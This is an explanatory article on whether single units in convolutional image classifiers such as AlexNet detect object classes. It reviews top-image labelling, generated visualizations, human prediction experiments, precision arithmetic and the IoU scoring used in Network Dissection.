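# Do individual neurons in convolutional networks detect object classes?

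## The question and the networks it concerns

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort images into classes. It computes many thousands of intermediate numbers between the pixels and the answer, and researchers call the parts that compute them units, or neurons. Some units respond strongly to photographs of one kind of thing, such as lamps, buses or dogs. *Object detectors emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) treats such units as object detectors. *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the networks it examined contain no object detectors, only units that respond to some unknown feature that appears more often with one class than with others. Listing what each unit stands for would explain much of a network if the first view is right, but would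 be misleading if the second is.

### From pixels to class scores

Much of the evidence comes from AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton introduced in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. A variant of it won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, where an error meant that the correct label was not among the five best guesses. Other classifiers surpassed it long ago, but it remains a standard example because so many people have studied its units.

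The input is an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. The first layer has 96 filters, each a block of 363 weights that covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours. The network places a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative sum with zero. It then shifts the filter by four pixels and repeats this until it has covered the image. The resulting grid of 55 × 55 values is the filter's activation map. The weights are the same at every position, so a pattern that produces a high value at the top left also produces one at the bottom right. A filter and its map together count as one unit.

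Max pooling then takes 3 × 3 neighbourhoods of the map, at every second position, and keeps only the largest value in each. This shrinks the map to 27 × 27 and makes the exact position of a pattern matter a little less. The second layer applies its filters to these pooled maps just as the first layer applied its filters to the pixels, and so on through five convolutional layers. The last, conv5, has 256 units, each with a map of 13 × 13 values.

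Each unit responds to an area of the original image, called its receptive field, which grows with every layer. Based on the network's geometry, the receptive field is 19 pixels wide after the first pooling step, 67 after the second and 195 after the last, which is most of the image. To measure how much of that area has any real influence, Zhou and colleagues pasted a small random patch over an image at about 5,000 different places and recorded how much each patch changed the unit's response. The effective width was about 18 pixels after the first pooling step, 37 after the second and only about 70 after the last.

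The layer after conv5 and its pooling step, fc6, is fully connected, so each of its 4,096 units has a separate weight for every one of the 9,216 pooled values. The next layer, fc7, has another 4,096 units. Each unit in these two layers outputs a single number per image rather than a map, so it does not directly record where anything was. The output layer has 1,000 units, one per class, and a final formula (the softmax) turns their values into probabilities that add up to one.

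The question concerns hidden units, those in any layer before the output. Training pushes an output unit for buses towards high values on bus images and low values on everything else, and the network's test accuracy shows how well this worked. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained all the layers on a single objective, the average log-probability of the correct label, which doesn't assign a class to any of the 256 units in conv5. The network could just as well represent a bus by a pattern spread over hundreds of units, none of which means much alone. Researchers call this a distributed code. Finding that a hidden unit detects a class would therefore reveal something about what training produces.

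### ImageNet and Places

The image collection used to train a network determines what its output units stand for and limits how researchers can test its hidden units. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the competition version of ImageNet, one of two collections that recur in this research. It has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, with 732 to 1,300 images per class. Nearly all the classes are objects or animals. In the average class, the object fills 35.8% of the picture. In a 224-pixel image, a square of that area would be about 134 pixels wide, roughly twice the width of the effective receptive field of a unit at the end of the convolutional layers. At any one position, such a unit will therefore often respond to part of an object rather than the whole.

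Two features of ImageNet's labels complicate any test of a hidden unit. Each image has only one label, even if it shows several objects. If a unit that detects buses responds to a photograph labelled "traffic light" because there is a bus behind the light, a count by labels will wrongly record an error. ImageNet also divides some categories much more finely than others, with 120 classes for dog breeds but three for buses (school bus, trolleybus and minibus). A unit that responded to all dogs and nothing else would score poorly against the label of any single breed, because fewer than one in a hundred of its responses would match.

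Places is a collection of more than 10 million photographs of scenes (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016, *Places*). Paid workers checked the name of the place in each, such as bedroom, canyon or bus station. The two most used subsets are Places205, with about 2.4 million training images in 205 classes, and Places365-Standard, with about 1.8 million in 365. The labels do not name the objects in the scene, so a network trained on Places has no label indicating that a picture contains a lamp.

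That makes Places the more interesting case. In their 2014 paper, Zhou and colleagues compared a network trained on ImageNet, which classified 57.4% of ImageNet images correctly, with a network of the same architecture trained on Places, which classified 50.0% of Places images correctly. They had reason to expect the scene network to represent objects, because when they deleted objects from bedroom pictures one at a time for as long as the network still gave the right answer, the bed remained in 87% of cases. The network evidently depends on something about beds, but this doesn't show that it has a bed unit. The Places labels don't show which images contain a given object, so testing whether a unit detects lamps, for example, requires another set of images with the objects marked.

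### Grandmother cells and the cat neuron

Neuroscientists had the same argument about brains decades earlier. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces its best-known term, "grandmother cell", to a joke Jerome Lettvin told students in a 1969 lecture at MIT. In the joke, a fictional Russian surgeon cut out the brain cells that encoded a patient's memory of his mother, then went on to study "grandmother cells". At about the same time, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed a serious version of the idea and called the cells gnostic units. Experiments had found cells that respond selectively, and the visual system seemed to process edges first, then shapes, then whole objects, so a cell for one particular person seemed a plausible final stage. But the term stayed vague, and Barwich notes that writers used it both for a cell that responds to one's own grandmother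 and for a cell that responds to grandmothers in general.

The opposing view was that the brain represents a face by a pattern of activity across many cells. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, counts Horace Barlow and Jeffrey Bowers among the defenders of grandmother cells, and David Plaut, James McClelland and Rodrigo Quian Quiroga among the opponents. Bowers also co-wrote the sceptical paper by Gale and colleagues, so the doubts about convolutional networks do not come from people who reject grandmother cells on principle. In earlier work, he had found that some units in small recurrent networks built to model short-term memory responded more to every instance of one letter or word than to anything else.

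It is hard to establish what a neuron in a human brain detects, because an experimenter can show a patient only so many pictures. One famous neuron responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that it also responded to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, without Aniston. The experimenter cannot know what else would have activated the cell. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* points out that a cell that stayed silent throughout might also have been selective for something that nobody showed. Artificial networks don't have this limitation, because a researcher can test every unit on every training image.

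Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) brought the idea into machine learning in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, which refers explicitly to grandmother neurons. They presented the work at a conference in 2012, and it became known for its "cat neuron". They trained a network of a billion connections to compress and reconstruct still frames from 10 million YouTube videos, without labels. They then tried 20 thresholds on every neuron, using a set of test images, and kept the neuron and threshold that best separated cat faces from other pictures. That neuron classified 74.8% of the images correctly. For human faces, the best neuron reached 81.7%. When they removed images with faces from the training set and trained the network again, that figure fell to 72.5%, so the selectivity came from exposure to faces.

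The cat neuron scored only ten points higher than a neuron that never responded, which would have scored 64.8% because about 35% of the test images showed cats. It misclassified a quarter of the images. It was also selected as the best neuron in the whole network using the same images on which its score was reported. The network was not convolutional, since its filters had different weights at different positions. Le and colleagues did establish that a hidden unit can become selective for a class without being given class labels.

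### Counting hits and false alarms

Accuracy is a poor score for a rare class. If one image in 1,000 shows a bus, a unit that never responds is right 99.9% of the time. The more useful measures come from four counts. Imagine a unit, a threshold for calling it active, and 100,000 images of which 100 show a bus:

| | Unit above threshold | Unit below threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 90 | 10 | 100 |
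| No bus | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Recall, or the hit rate, is the share of buses that bring the unit above threshold, here 90 of 100 (90%). The false-positive rate is the share of other images that do so, here 999 of 99,900 (1%). Precision is the share of the unit's above-threshold responses that belong to buses. It is only 90 of 1,089 (about 8%), even though the other two rates look excellent. The false-discovery share is one minus precision, or about 92%.

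There is no contradiction between these figures. One per cent of a very large group is simply more than 90% of a very small one. If *r* is recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *p* the share of images that belong to the class, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* at one half, the same unit would have a precision of 99%. With *p* at one in 1,000, its false-positive rate would have to be below 0.1% for half of its responses to be to buses. Real tests are closer to the second case. Of the 721,536 images that Gale and colleagues ran through AlexNet, 1,241 were of monarch butterflies. A unit that responded to every monarch and had a false-positive rate of 1% would have a precision of about 15%.

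A unit can therefore be selective for a rare class despite low precision, and it can have a low false-positive rate even when most of its responses are to other classes. Which of the two error measures a paper reports also needs checking. Gale and colleagues define the "false alarm rate" as the false-positive rate, but they explain the very high values they give under that name in a way that makes clear they are false-discovery shares.

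### Four claims in one sentence

"This unit detects buses" can mean several things, and people on different sides of the dispute have often tested different ones.

- The unit's strongest responses are to buses. To check this, one looks at the few dozen images that excite it most.
- The unit marks where the bus is. Here one compares its activation map with an outline of the bus, usually by intersection over union, a measure of how far two areas coincide.
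- The unit separates images with buses from images without them. This calls for recall and precision over a whole collection.
- The network uses the unit to recognise buses. That is a claim about cause, and the usual test is to set the unit's output to zero and see what the network then gets wrong.

A unit can pass one of these tests and fail another. An ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images, so if a unit's 60 strongest responses are all to images from one of the larger classes, they cover only about 5% of that class. The unit might not respond to the other 95%. A unit that responds to road surface might separate bus images from most others quite well without ever marking the bus itself. Another unit might outline buses accurately while later layers give its output almost no weight. The network may also use a unit to recognize buses because that unit responds to large windows.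 Removing it would then impair recognition of trains and shop fronts as well as buses.

Calling a unit an "object detector" suggests at least that it separates images of the class from other images, but there is no agreed standard for how well it must do so. Gale and colleagues concede that this is partly a matter of terminology. The strictest standard they mention is perfect separation, as in a grandmother cell. A milder one requires a threshold at which the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, which means recall and precision are both above one half. At the threshold in the table, the imaginary bus unit has more hits than misses, 90 against 10, but it fails this standard because it has 999 false alarms.

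## Naming units from the images that excite them most

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to collect the images that excite it most and look for what they have in common. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2014 for their ImageNet network and their Places network, and the claim that hidden units detect objects is based largely on their results. Other researchers have since used artificial images instead of photographs, or tested whether people who have studied the images that excite a unit most can predict its response to a new one.

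### Labels from the top 60 images

Zhou and colleagues ran about 200,000 images through both networks, roughly half showing objects and half showing scenes. For each unit, they kept the images that activated it most. A strong response to a street photograph could come from a car, a window or the sky, so they then had to find which part of the image caused it.

To find the part of each top image that excited a unit, they used the same occlusion test that gave them the effective receptive fields. They covered 11 × 11 pixel patches of the image at intervals of three pixels and mapped where this strongly affected the unit's activation. They then centred the maps from a unit's top images on its most active position and averaged them to get the size and shape of the region that drives the unit. They used this result to cut each top image down to the areas where the unit's activation was above a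 threshold.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked at the 60 top segments for a unit. They named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. The screen also included three images with strongly negative scores for the unit as an attention check, and workers could not submit their answers until they had marked these as misfits.

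A unit's top-60 precision is the share of its top 60 images that fit the label. This is ordinary precision with the threshold set so high that only 60 images pass. Georgia Tech's *What's going on inside deep networks?*, a set of course slides about the study, gives examples from the last convolutional layer of the Places network: units labelled "legs" (96%), "ocean" (93%), "lamps" (84%), "pool table" (70%) and "dinner table" (60%). Zhou and colleagues used a cutoff of 75%, which the last two miss. About 60% of the units in each layer met it.

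Among the units above the threshold, the kind of label changed with depth. In the first two layers, more units had labels for simple elements and colours. Objects and scenes became more common in later layers. The Places network had a larger share of both than the ImageNet network, although it had learned only from the names of places and the ImageNet network had learned from object labels. The ImageNet network had more units for object parts, which were most common around the fourth convolutional layer.

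The two sources differ on how many object units the Places network has in its last layer, pool5, which holds the pooled maps of the 256 conv5 units. The Georgia Tech slides give 151 object units for the Places network and 59 for the ImageNet network. The paper states that 115 pool5 units in the Places network do not detect objects, which leaves 141, and it gives no total for the ImageNet network. Neither source explains the difference of ten. These totals count units rather than kinds of object, and several units often share a label. The Places network had 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps, each responding to a different type of lamp. The ImageNet network had 15 for dogs, plus several for parts of dogs.

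Zhou and colleagues got these counts by manually matching the workers' labels to the object names used in SUN, a collection of scene photographs. Their description of this step does not mention the 75% threshold. If about 60% of 256 units met it, roughly 154 did, so a count of 141 or 151 includes either nearly every unit that met the threshold or some that didn't. It is safer to read each count as the number of units whose top images reminded someone of an object.

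Even a precision of 96% is weaker evidence than it sounds. The same person chose the label after seeing the images and then judged whether they fitted it, and a broad label such as "animals" fits more pictures than a narrow one. If buildings appear in a large share of the scene photographs, a unit with only a mild preference for them could also fill its top 60 with buildings. The label is also based on only the top 0.03% of images, or 60 out of 200,000.

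Gale and colleagues calculated a version of the score that depends less on judgement. They took the 60 ImageNet images that excited a unit most and found the largest share with the same class label. Of the 2,239 units they examined in fc7, the last hidden layer, 14 scored above 90%. Their version is stricter in that ImageNet labels each breed of dog separately, whereas a worker would write "dogs" and accept them all. But it is also more lenient, because it uses the label of the whole photograph, so a unit that responded to the flowers behind a butterfly would score as high as one that responded to the butterfly.

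### Why a network trained on scenes would learn objects

The Places network learned its lamp units without lamp labels, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the task. A room is a bedroom largely because of the objects in it, but these can be almost anywhere in the room, unlike the eyes and mouth of a face. A template for the whole room would therefore fit few bedrooms. A filter that responds to beds works wherever the bed is, and it also helps distinguish other kinds of room. In this sense objects form a distributed code for scenes, because many scenes share the same objects and the combination of objects identifies the scene.

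Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation against a simpler one, that the network learns whatever objects appear most often. Using 8,220 SUN images in which annotators had outlined every object, they compared the number of pool5 units for each object with how often the object appeared and with the number of scene categories for which it was the single most useful clue. The correlation was 0.54 with frequency and 0.84 with usefulness.

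This is good evidence that training favours whatever separates one scene from another, but it does not show whether the units respond to the objects themselves. A unit that responded to the folds of a bedspread would help the network recognise bedrooms nearly as well as a bed unit, and workers would probably label it "bed" because its top segments would all show beds. Zhou and colleagues write that the 115 units without an object label could reflect incomplete training, or could describe scenes by textures and parts in a way that complements the objects.

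### Images made to excite a unit

Photographs have an obvious drawback here, since things that occur together in the world occur together in the top images. If a unit's 60 favourite pictures all show the faces of dogs, they also all show the eyes of dogs, and nobody can tell from them which of the two the unit needs. Activation maximization was supposed to solve this. Instead of searching a collection for the best image, a program makes one. It starts from random noise, calculates for every pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value would increase the unit's activation, changes all the pixels a little in the right direction and repeats this many times. If φ(x) is the unit's activation for an image x, the program is looking for

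x\* = argmax φ(x),

the image for which φ is highest. Whatever does not raise the activation has no reason to appear in it.

Changing the pixels freely usually produces a noisy pattern that means nothing to a person, so researchers add constraints that keep the image closer to a photograph. As a strong constraint, Gale and colleagues used a second neural network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a realistic picture. Over 200 steps, their program adjusted these numbers rather than the pixels, with small additional terms that rewarded realism and variety. They made 100 images for each unit and arranged them in a ten-by-ten panel.

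The experiment covered 3,299 panels from AlexNet trained on ImageNet: one for each of the 256 units in conv5, one for each of 2,048 units in fc6 (half the layer), and 995 for units in the output layer. Five or six paid volunteers judged whether the images in each panel had an object, an animal or a place in common and, if so, named it. A shared colour, shape or texture did not count.

| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Of these, name matches the class of the most exciting photograph |
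|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

In conv5, 4.3% is 11 units. Volunteers who saw an object in these panels mostly agreed on what it was, but the name they gave usually did not match the class of the photograph that excited the unit most. One of the clearer cases was a conv5 unit whose panel everyone took to show dogs. The photograph that excited it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class that excited it most on average was "monitor".

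The output layer serves as a control, since training assigned a class to each of its units. Only 59.3% of them passed, so the test misses many units that are certainly selective for a class. If it missed the same proportion in conv5, the true share of class-selective units there would still be only about 7%, rather than 4.3%.

Zhou and colleagues found a larger share of object units in an ImageNet network with the same architecture. According to the slides, 59 units in conv5, or 23%, were object units, compared with 4.3% in the experiment by Gale and colleagues. Much of this gap may arise because Gale and colleagues required at least four out of five people to see an object, while Zhou and colleagues seem to have relied on one worker's label. Of all the answers Gale and colleagues collected for conv5, 21.7% were "yes", which is close to 23%. But the two studies used different pictures, so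 the match could be a coincidence.

The generated images are themselves open to doubt. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) point out in *VITAL* that when a second network draws the image, one cannot tell which parts come from the unit and which from the network that draws. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether images made without a second network pass through the network being studied in the same way as photographs. They made images for the output units of Inception V1, also called GoogLeNet, because the class of an output unit is known. They then compared the activations in every earlier layer with those for real photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The generated images scored about 0 through the first two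 thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its generated images show anything while its behaviour on photographs barely changes.

VITAL is meant to fix this by matching real photographs instead of maximizing the unit's activation. It adjusts the image until the activations in the layers below the unit have the same distribution as they do for real photographs, giving more weight to those that contribute to the unit's response. Grass behind a bird may excite many channels, but it should disappear from the picture if it contributes nothing to a beak unit's response. For a hidden unit, however, the distribution comes from the photographs that excite it most, so the method provides no information about its weaker responses either.

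### Predicting a unit's response

People can name what they see in a set of pictures, but this doesn't show whether the name is right. A better test is to have them predict how the unit responds to new images. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people nine images that strongly excited a unit of Inception V1 and nine that excited it least. The participants then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the range, and had to pick the one that excited the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

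People were right 82% of the time when the examples were generated images. With photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered several seconds faster. Experts did no better than lay people. Units that other researchers had picked out as especially clear were not significantly easier than units chosen at random, which is evidence against the common suspicion that published examples are unrepresentative. But people were right only 73% of the time when they saw a single strongly exciting photograph and no weakly exciting ones.

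These figures show that the top images of most units have something in common that people can recognise. But the task is very easy, because a person who can tell dogs from landscapes will succeed whether the unit responds to dogs, fur or large brown shapes in the middle of the picture.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90 × 90 pixels covered in a different place. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more, which requires some idea of which part of the picture matters. People who saw no example images were right 60% of the time. Generated examples raised this to 67%, and photographs did about equally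 well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, without knowing anything about the unit, was right 63% of the time.

This may be the most informative of the prediction studies for the dispute about detectors, because it comes closest to testing whether a unit needs the object or something that appears with it. People could hardly tell which from the top images. The generated images, which were supposed to separate what excites the unit from what merely appears alongside it, helped no more than photographs. However, the squares were large and all the same shape, so the task could not distinguish between nearby features, such as a dog's eyes and its muzzle.

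Units in newer and larger networks are no easier to predict. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 answers to Borowski's task for 767 units in nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. People shown photographs as examples scored around 80% for every network, and they scored no higher for any of the newer networks than for GoogLeNet, the oldest.

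They then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by keeping the same examples but choosing new photographs from less extreme points in the range. The strong one might come from the 99th percentile, meaning it still excited the unit more than 99% of images did. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were generated images. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

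The implications for object detectors depend on how common the object is. Each ImageNet class makes up about 0.1% of the images, so even for a perfect monarch butterfly detector, the images at the 99th percentile of its responses would not show monarchs. Failure to predict its responses there would not be evidence that it detects something else. All dogs together make up about 12%, so if a unit detected dogs, photographs at the 99th and 95th percentiles should still show dogs, and someone who had seen its top images should find the task easy. Accuracy fell for almost every unit, and units that had been easy in the original task did not reliably stay easy, so it is unlikely that many of the tested units detect a category as broad as dogs.

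Two later studies cast doubt on how much of the success in the original task came from understanding the unit. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that has no concept of an object. It measures how similar two images look, using a model fitted to human judgements of similarity. For each new photograph *q*, it calculates *d*(*q*), the average similarity to the strong examples minus the average similarity to the weak ones. Its probability of choosing correctly is then

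p = σ(α · [*d*(*q*⁺) − *d*(*q*⁻)]),

where *q*⁺ is the photograph that really excites the unit more, *q*⁻ is the other one, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The constant α is the only thing they fitted to the human results. The program's score for a unit had a correlation of 0.80 with the human score, close to the 0.82 that the noise in the human data allows. In a new experiment with 236 people, the units that the program had rated hardest also proved hardest for them. Applied to more than 70 million units in 835 networks, it gave lower scores to networks that classify images more accurately.

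Matching images by appearance predicts well which units people find easy, so a high score may show only that a unit's top images look alike. A detector for an object, a texture or an outline could equally produce such images.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that people scored above chance without seeing the images that strongly excite a unit. They repeated the task for two of the nine networks, replacing those images with ones from the exact middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Guessing would have given a score of 50%, but people scored 60.0% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which is a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. Colin and colleagues attribute this to elimination, because the weakly exciting images show what the unit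 does not respond to, and this is sometimes enough to rule out one of the two photographs. The original score for ResNet-50 was 83%, so the strongly exciting images added about 23 points, not the full 33 points by which that score exceeded chance.

They therefore designed two tasks that participants cannot answer by eliminating a wrong option. Participants either click where they expect the response in a new image, or describe in their own words what drives it. The researchers have so far used these tasks only on vision transformers, and on directions (weighted combinations of units) instead of single units, so the scores are not direct evidence about convolutional units. Still, people were most confident in their descriptions for DINOv2, a network that ranked last of six for both click accuracy and agreement between different people's descriptions, which is a reason for caution when naming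 units by eye.

### What the top images leave out

Geirhos and colleagues give a mathematical reason why no set of top images can describe a unit completely. A unit is a function that assigns a number to every possible image. Suppose someone knows which images get the highest and lowest values, and what those values are, and wants to predict the unit's response to a new image. Always guessing the midpoint is never off by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for any network there is another with the same two extremes on which the rule is off by at least that much. No rule can even guarantee to tell whether a response is nearer the top or the bottom. The proof concerns the worst case, and trained networks are not arbitrary functions. People do beat chance in the experiments, but they do so because of regularities in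 these particular networks, which knowing the maximum does not guarantee.

The top 60 images leave out two kinds of image. The first kind shows other things that excite the unit less strongly. If the 60 strongest responses are all to lamps, a worker will write "lamp" and give the unit a precision of 100%, even if thousands of images of mushrooms and umbrellas produce responses at 70% of the maximum. Those weaker responses are as much a part of what the unit contributes as the peaks, because later layers receive them too.

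The other kind consists of members of the class that fail to excite the unit. Gale and colleagues describe a unit in fc6 whose top 60 images include 59 monarch butterflies, a precision of 98%. The other 1,182 of the 1,241 monarchs excited the unit less than those 60 images did. Their activations cover the whole range, and the unit did not respond at all to 72 of them. A worker will never see those 72, no matter how many top images the researcher shows. To find them, the researcher has to start from the class and check the unit's response to every image in it.

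## Comparing activation maps with segmentation masks

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method of the same name that labels units by calculation instead of asking workers to name each unit's top images. It uses photographs in which people have already outlined lamps, beds and hundreds of other things. Each outline is stored as a segmentation mask, a map of the pixels that belong to a concept. The method measures how well the area where a unit is active coincides with each mask. The calculation includes the lamps that fail to activate a "lamp" unit as well as those that activate it most. Nobody has to look at the unit's images, so the method can label every unit in a network.

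### The Broden images

A unit may respond to anything from a colour to a whole room, so Bau and colleagues needed masks for many kinds of concept. They merged several existing collections into one called Broden (for "broadly and densely labelled"), which has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts in six categories.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
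| Scene | 468 | 38 | ADE |
| Object | 584 | 491 | ADE, Pascal-Context |
| Part | 234 | 854 | ADE, Pascal-Part |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Generated by a program |

The rows add up to 1,376 rather than 1,197. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but a word that names both an object and a part may count twice in the table and once in the total.

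Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, while most other labels apply to individual pixels. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, dropped distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", and kept only concepts with at least ten images. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on the left front leg of a cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

### From activation map to label

For each unit in a convolutional layer, the procedure has six steps.

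1. The program runs every Broden image through the network and keeps the unit's activation map. The network needs no further training.
2. It pools the values from all these maps and finds the threshold that only 0.5% of them exceed. A conv5 unit in AlexNet has 169 values per image, so about 53,500 of its 10.7 million values pass.
3. It enlarges each map to the size of the mask by bilinear interpolation. Each map value goes to the centre of the unit's receptive field at that position, and every pixel in between gets a weighted average of the nearest four values.
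4. It marks a pixel as active if the enlarged map reaches the threshold there.
5. For each concept, it counts the pixels that are both active and labelled, counts the pixels that are at least one of the two, adds up both counts over the images and divides the first total by the second.
6. It labels the unit with the concept that has the highest result, provided this exceeds 0.04.

The result of step 5 is the intersection over union, or IoU. If *M*(x) is the set of active pixels in image x and *L*(x) the set of pixels labelled with the concept, then

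IoU = Σ |*M*(x) ∩ *L*(x)| / Σ |*M*(x) ∪ *L*(x)|,

where the bars stand for the number of pixels in a set. It is 0 if the two areas never meet and 1 if they always coincide.

The sums include every image with at least one label from the same category as the concept. For "lamp", these are all images with object labels, whether or not they show a lamp, so a unit's score falls if it is active on pictures without lamps. The sums exclude images that have only a texture label, because nobody marked any lamps in them. Adding up pixels before dividing gives large objects more weight. A bus that fills 40% of a picture counts as much as 40 buses that each fill 1% of a picture.

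The threshold includes far more than the top 60 images. If a unit's active area typically fills a tenth of a picture, the unit will be active in 5% of Broden, or about 3,200 images. Still, the method treats every response below the threshold as zero.

Bau and colleagues call a unit that passes step 6 a detector. "Concept-matching unit" is a more cautious name, and the caution is appropriate because of how the IoU is calculated.

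### What an IoU of 0.04 means

Suppose the scored images have 10,000 pixels. A unit is active on 50 of them (0.5%), and 500 have the label "lamp". If 22 of the active pixels are on lamps, the union is 50 + 500 − 22 = 528 pixels and the IoU is 22/528, or 0.042. The unit passes, but it would fail with one fewer active pixel on lamps. Its pixel precision is 22/50 (44%), and its pixel recall is 22/500 (4.4%).

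If the same 50 pixels were scattered at random, about 5% of them, or 2.5 pixels, would fall on lamps. That gives an IoU of 2.5/547.5, or about 0.005. The passing unit overlaps with lamps nearly nine times as much as expected by chance, so its activation is clearly related to lamps.

A unit with all 50 of its active pixels on lamps would have an IoU of 50/500, or 0.10. The threshold leaves the unit only 50 active pixels to cover 500 lamp pixels, so 0.10 is the highest possible score in this case, even though it looks like a poor match.

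The same holds for any concept that covers much more than 0.5% of the pixels. Let *a* be the share of pixels where the unit is active, *m* the share with the concept's label and *p* the unit's pixel precision. Then

IoU = *pa* / (*a* + *m* − *pa*).

The highest possible IoU is the smaller of *a* and *m* divided by the larger. Setting the IoU to 0.04 and solving for *p* gives the precision at which a unit reaches the cut-off, *p* = (1 + *m*/*a*)/26. With *a* at 0.5%, the results are:

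| Share of pixels with the label | IoU by chance | Highest possible IoU | Precision at the cut-off | Recall at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.20 | 4.6% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 0.003 | 1.00 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 2.5% | 0.004 | 0.20 | 23% | 4.6% |
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.10 | 42% | 4.2% |
| 12.5% | 0.005 | 0.04 | 100% | 4.0% |

The cut-off is therefore harder to meet for some concepts than others, depending on how many pixels they cover. A unit can match a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels even if over 90% of the unit's active area is elsewhere. But no unit can match a concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels, or an eighth or more, however well its active area is placed. Colours come close to the upper limit. Every pixel has one of 11 colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of the pixels, and the highest possible IoU for it is about 0.055.

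*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained, and notes that even the best units shown reach an IoU of only about 30%. The criticism of the cut-off is fair. Bau and colleagues' only defence is that other values change the number of matching units but not the ranking of networks. This is a reasonable defence for comparing networks, but it doesn't justify calling any particular unit a detector.

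A unit's IoU can only be close to 1 if its concept covers about 0.5% of the pixels. Bau, Zhou and colleagues show 30 selected units for houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes on the *Network Dissection* project page, with IoUs from 0.058 to 0.293. The IoU alone doesn't show how precise a unit is. If the concept behind the highest score covered exactly 0.5% of the pixels, the unit's precision and recall would both be about 45%, but if it covered 1.7%, nearly all the unit's active pixels would fall on the concept.

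Pixel recall also doesn't measure how many lamps a unit finds. The imaginary lamp unit might mark a small patch on every lamp, or it might mark all of one lamp in 23 and miss the rest. Its pixel recall would be about 4.4% in both cases, but in the first it would respond to every photograph of a lamp and in the second to very few. The dispute about object detectors is largely about this difference, and settling it requires counting the lamp images to which a unit responds.

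All these figures assume that the unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels in the scored images, which is its average across Broden. The actual share can differ because the threshold is calculated from all the images, while the score is calculated from only some of them. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) counts 19,733 images from ADE and 10,103 from Pascal in Broden. These two sources supply all the object labels and make up just under half of the collection. Even if a lamp unit were active only in these images, its active share there would be about 1.1%, which would raise the highest possible score in the example from 0.10 to about 0.21. The difference can be much larger for textures. At most about 6,600 images have a texture label, so a unit active only in those could have an active share of nearly 5% there.

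### Coarse maps and the two thresholds

In conv5 of AlexNet, neighbouring map values are 16 pixels apart in the image, and interpolation can't recover detail missing from the map. The active area is usually a rounded blob, whatever the shape of the object. If a street light 4 pixels wide runs down the middle of an active band 16 pixels wide, the IoU for that part of the picture is 0.25, even though the unit has detected the street light.

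Enlargement also changes how much of the image is active. If a single map value is twice the threshold and surrounded by zeros, the area above the threshold after interpolation is only about 60% of the 16 × 16 square that the value represents. At four times the threshold, the area is about 1.6 times that square, while a value just above the threshold leaves almost no active area. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a short version of the 2017 paper, describes the threshold as selecting 0.5% of the pixels, but the full paper sets it on the original map values, so the share of pixels selected after enlargement may differ from 0.5%.

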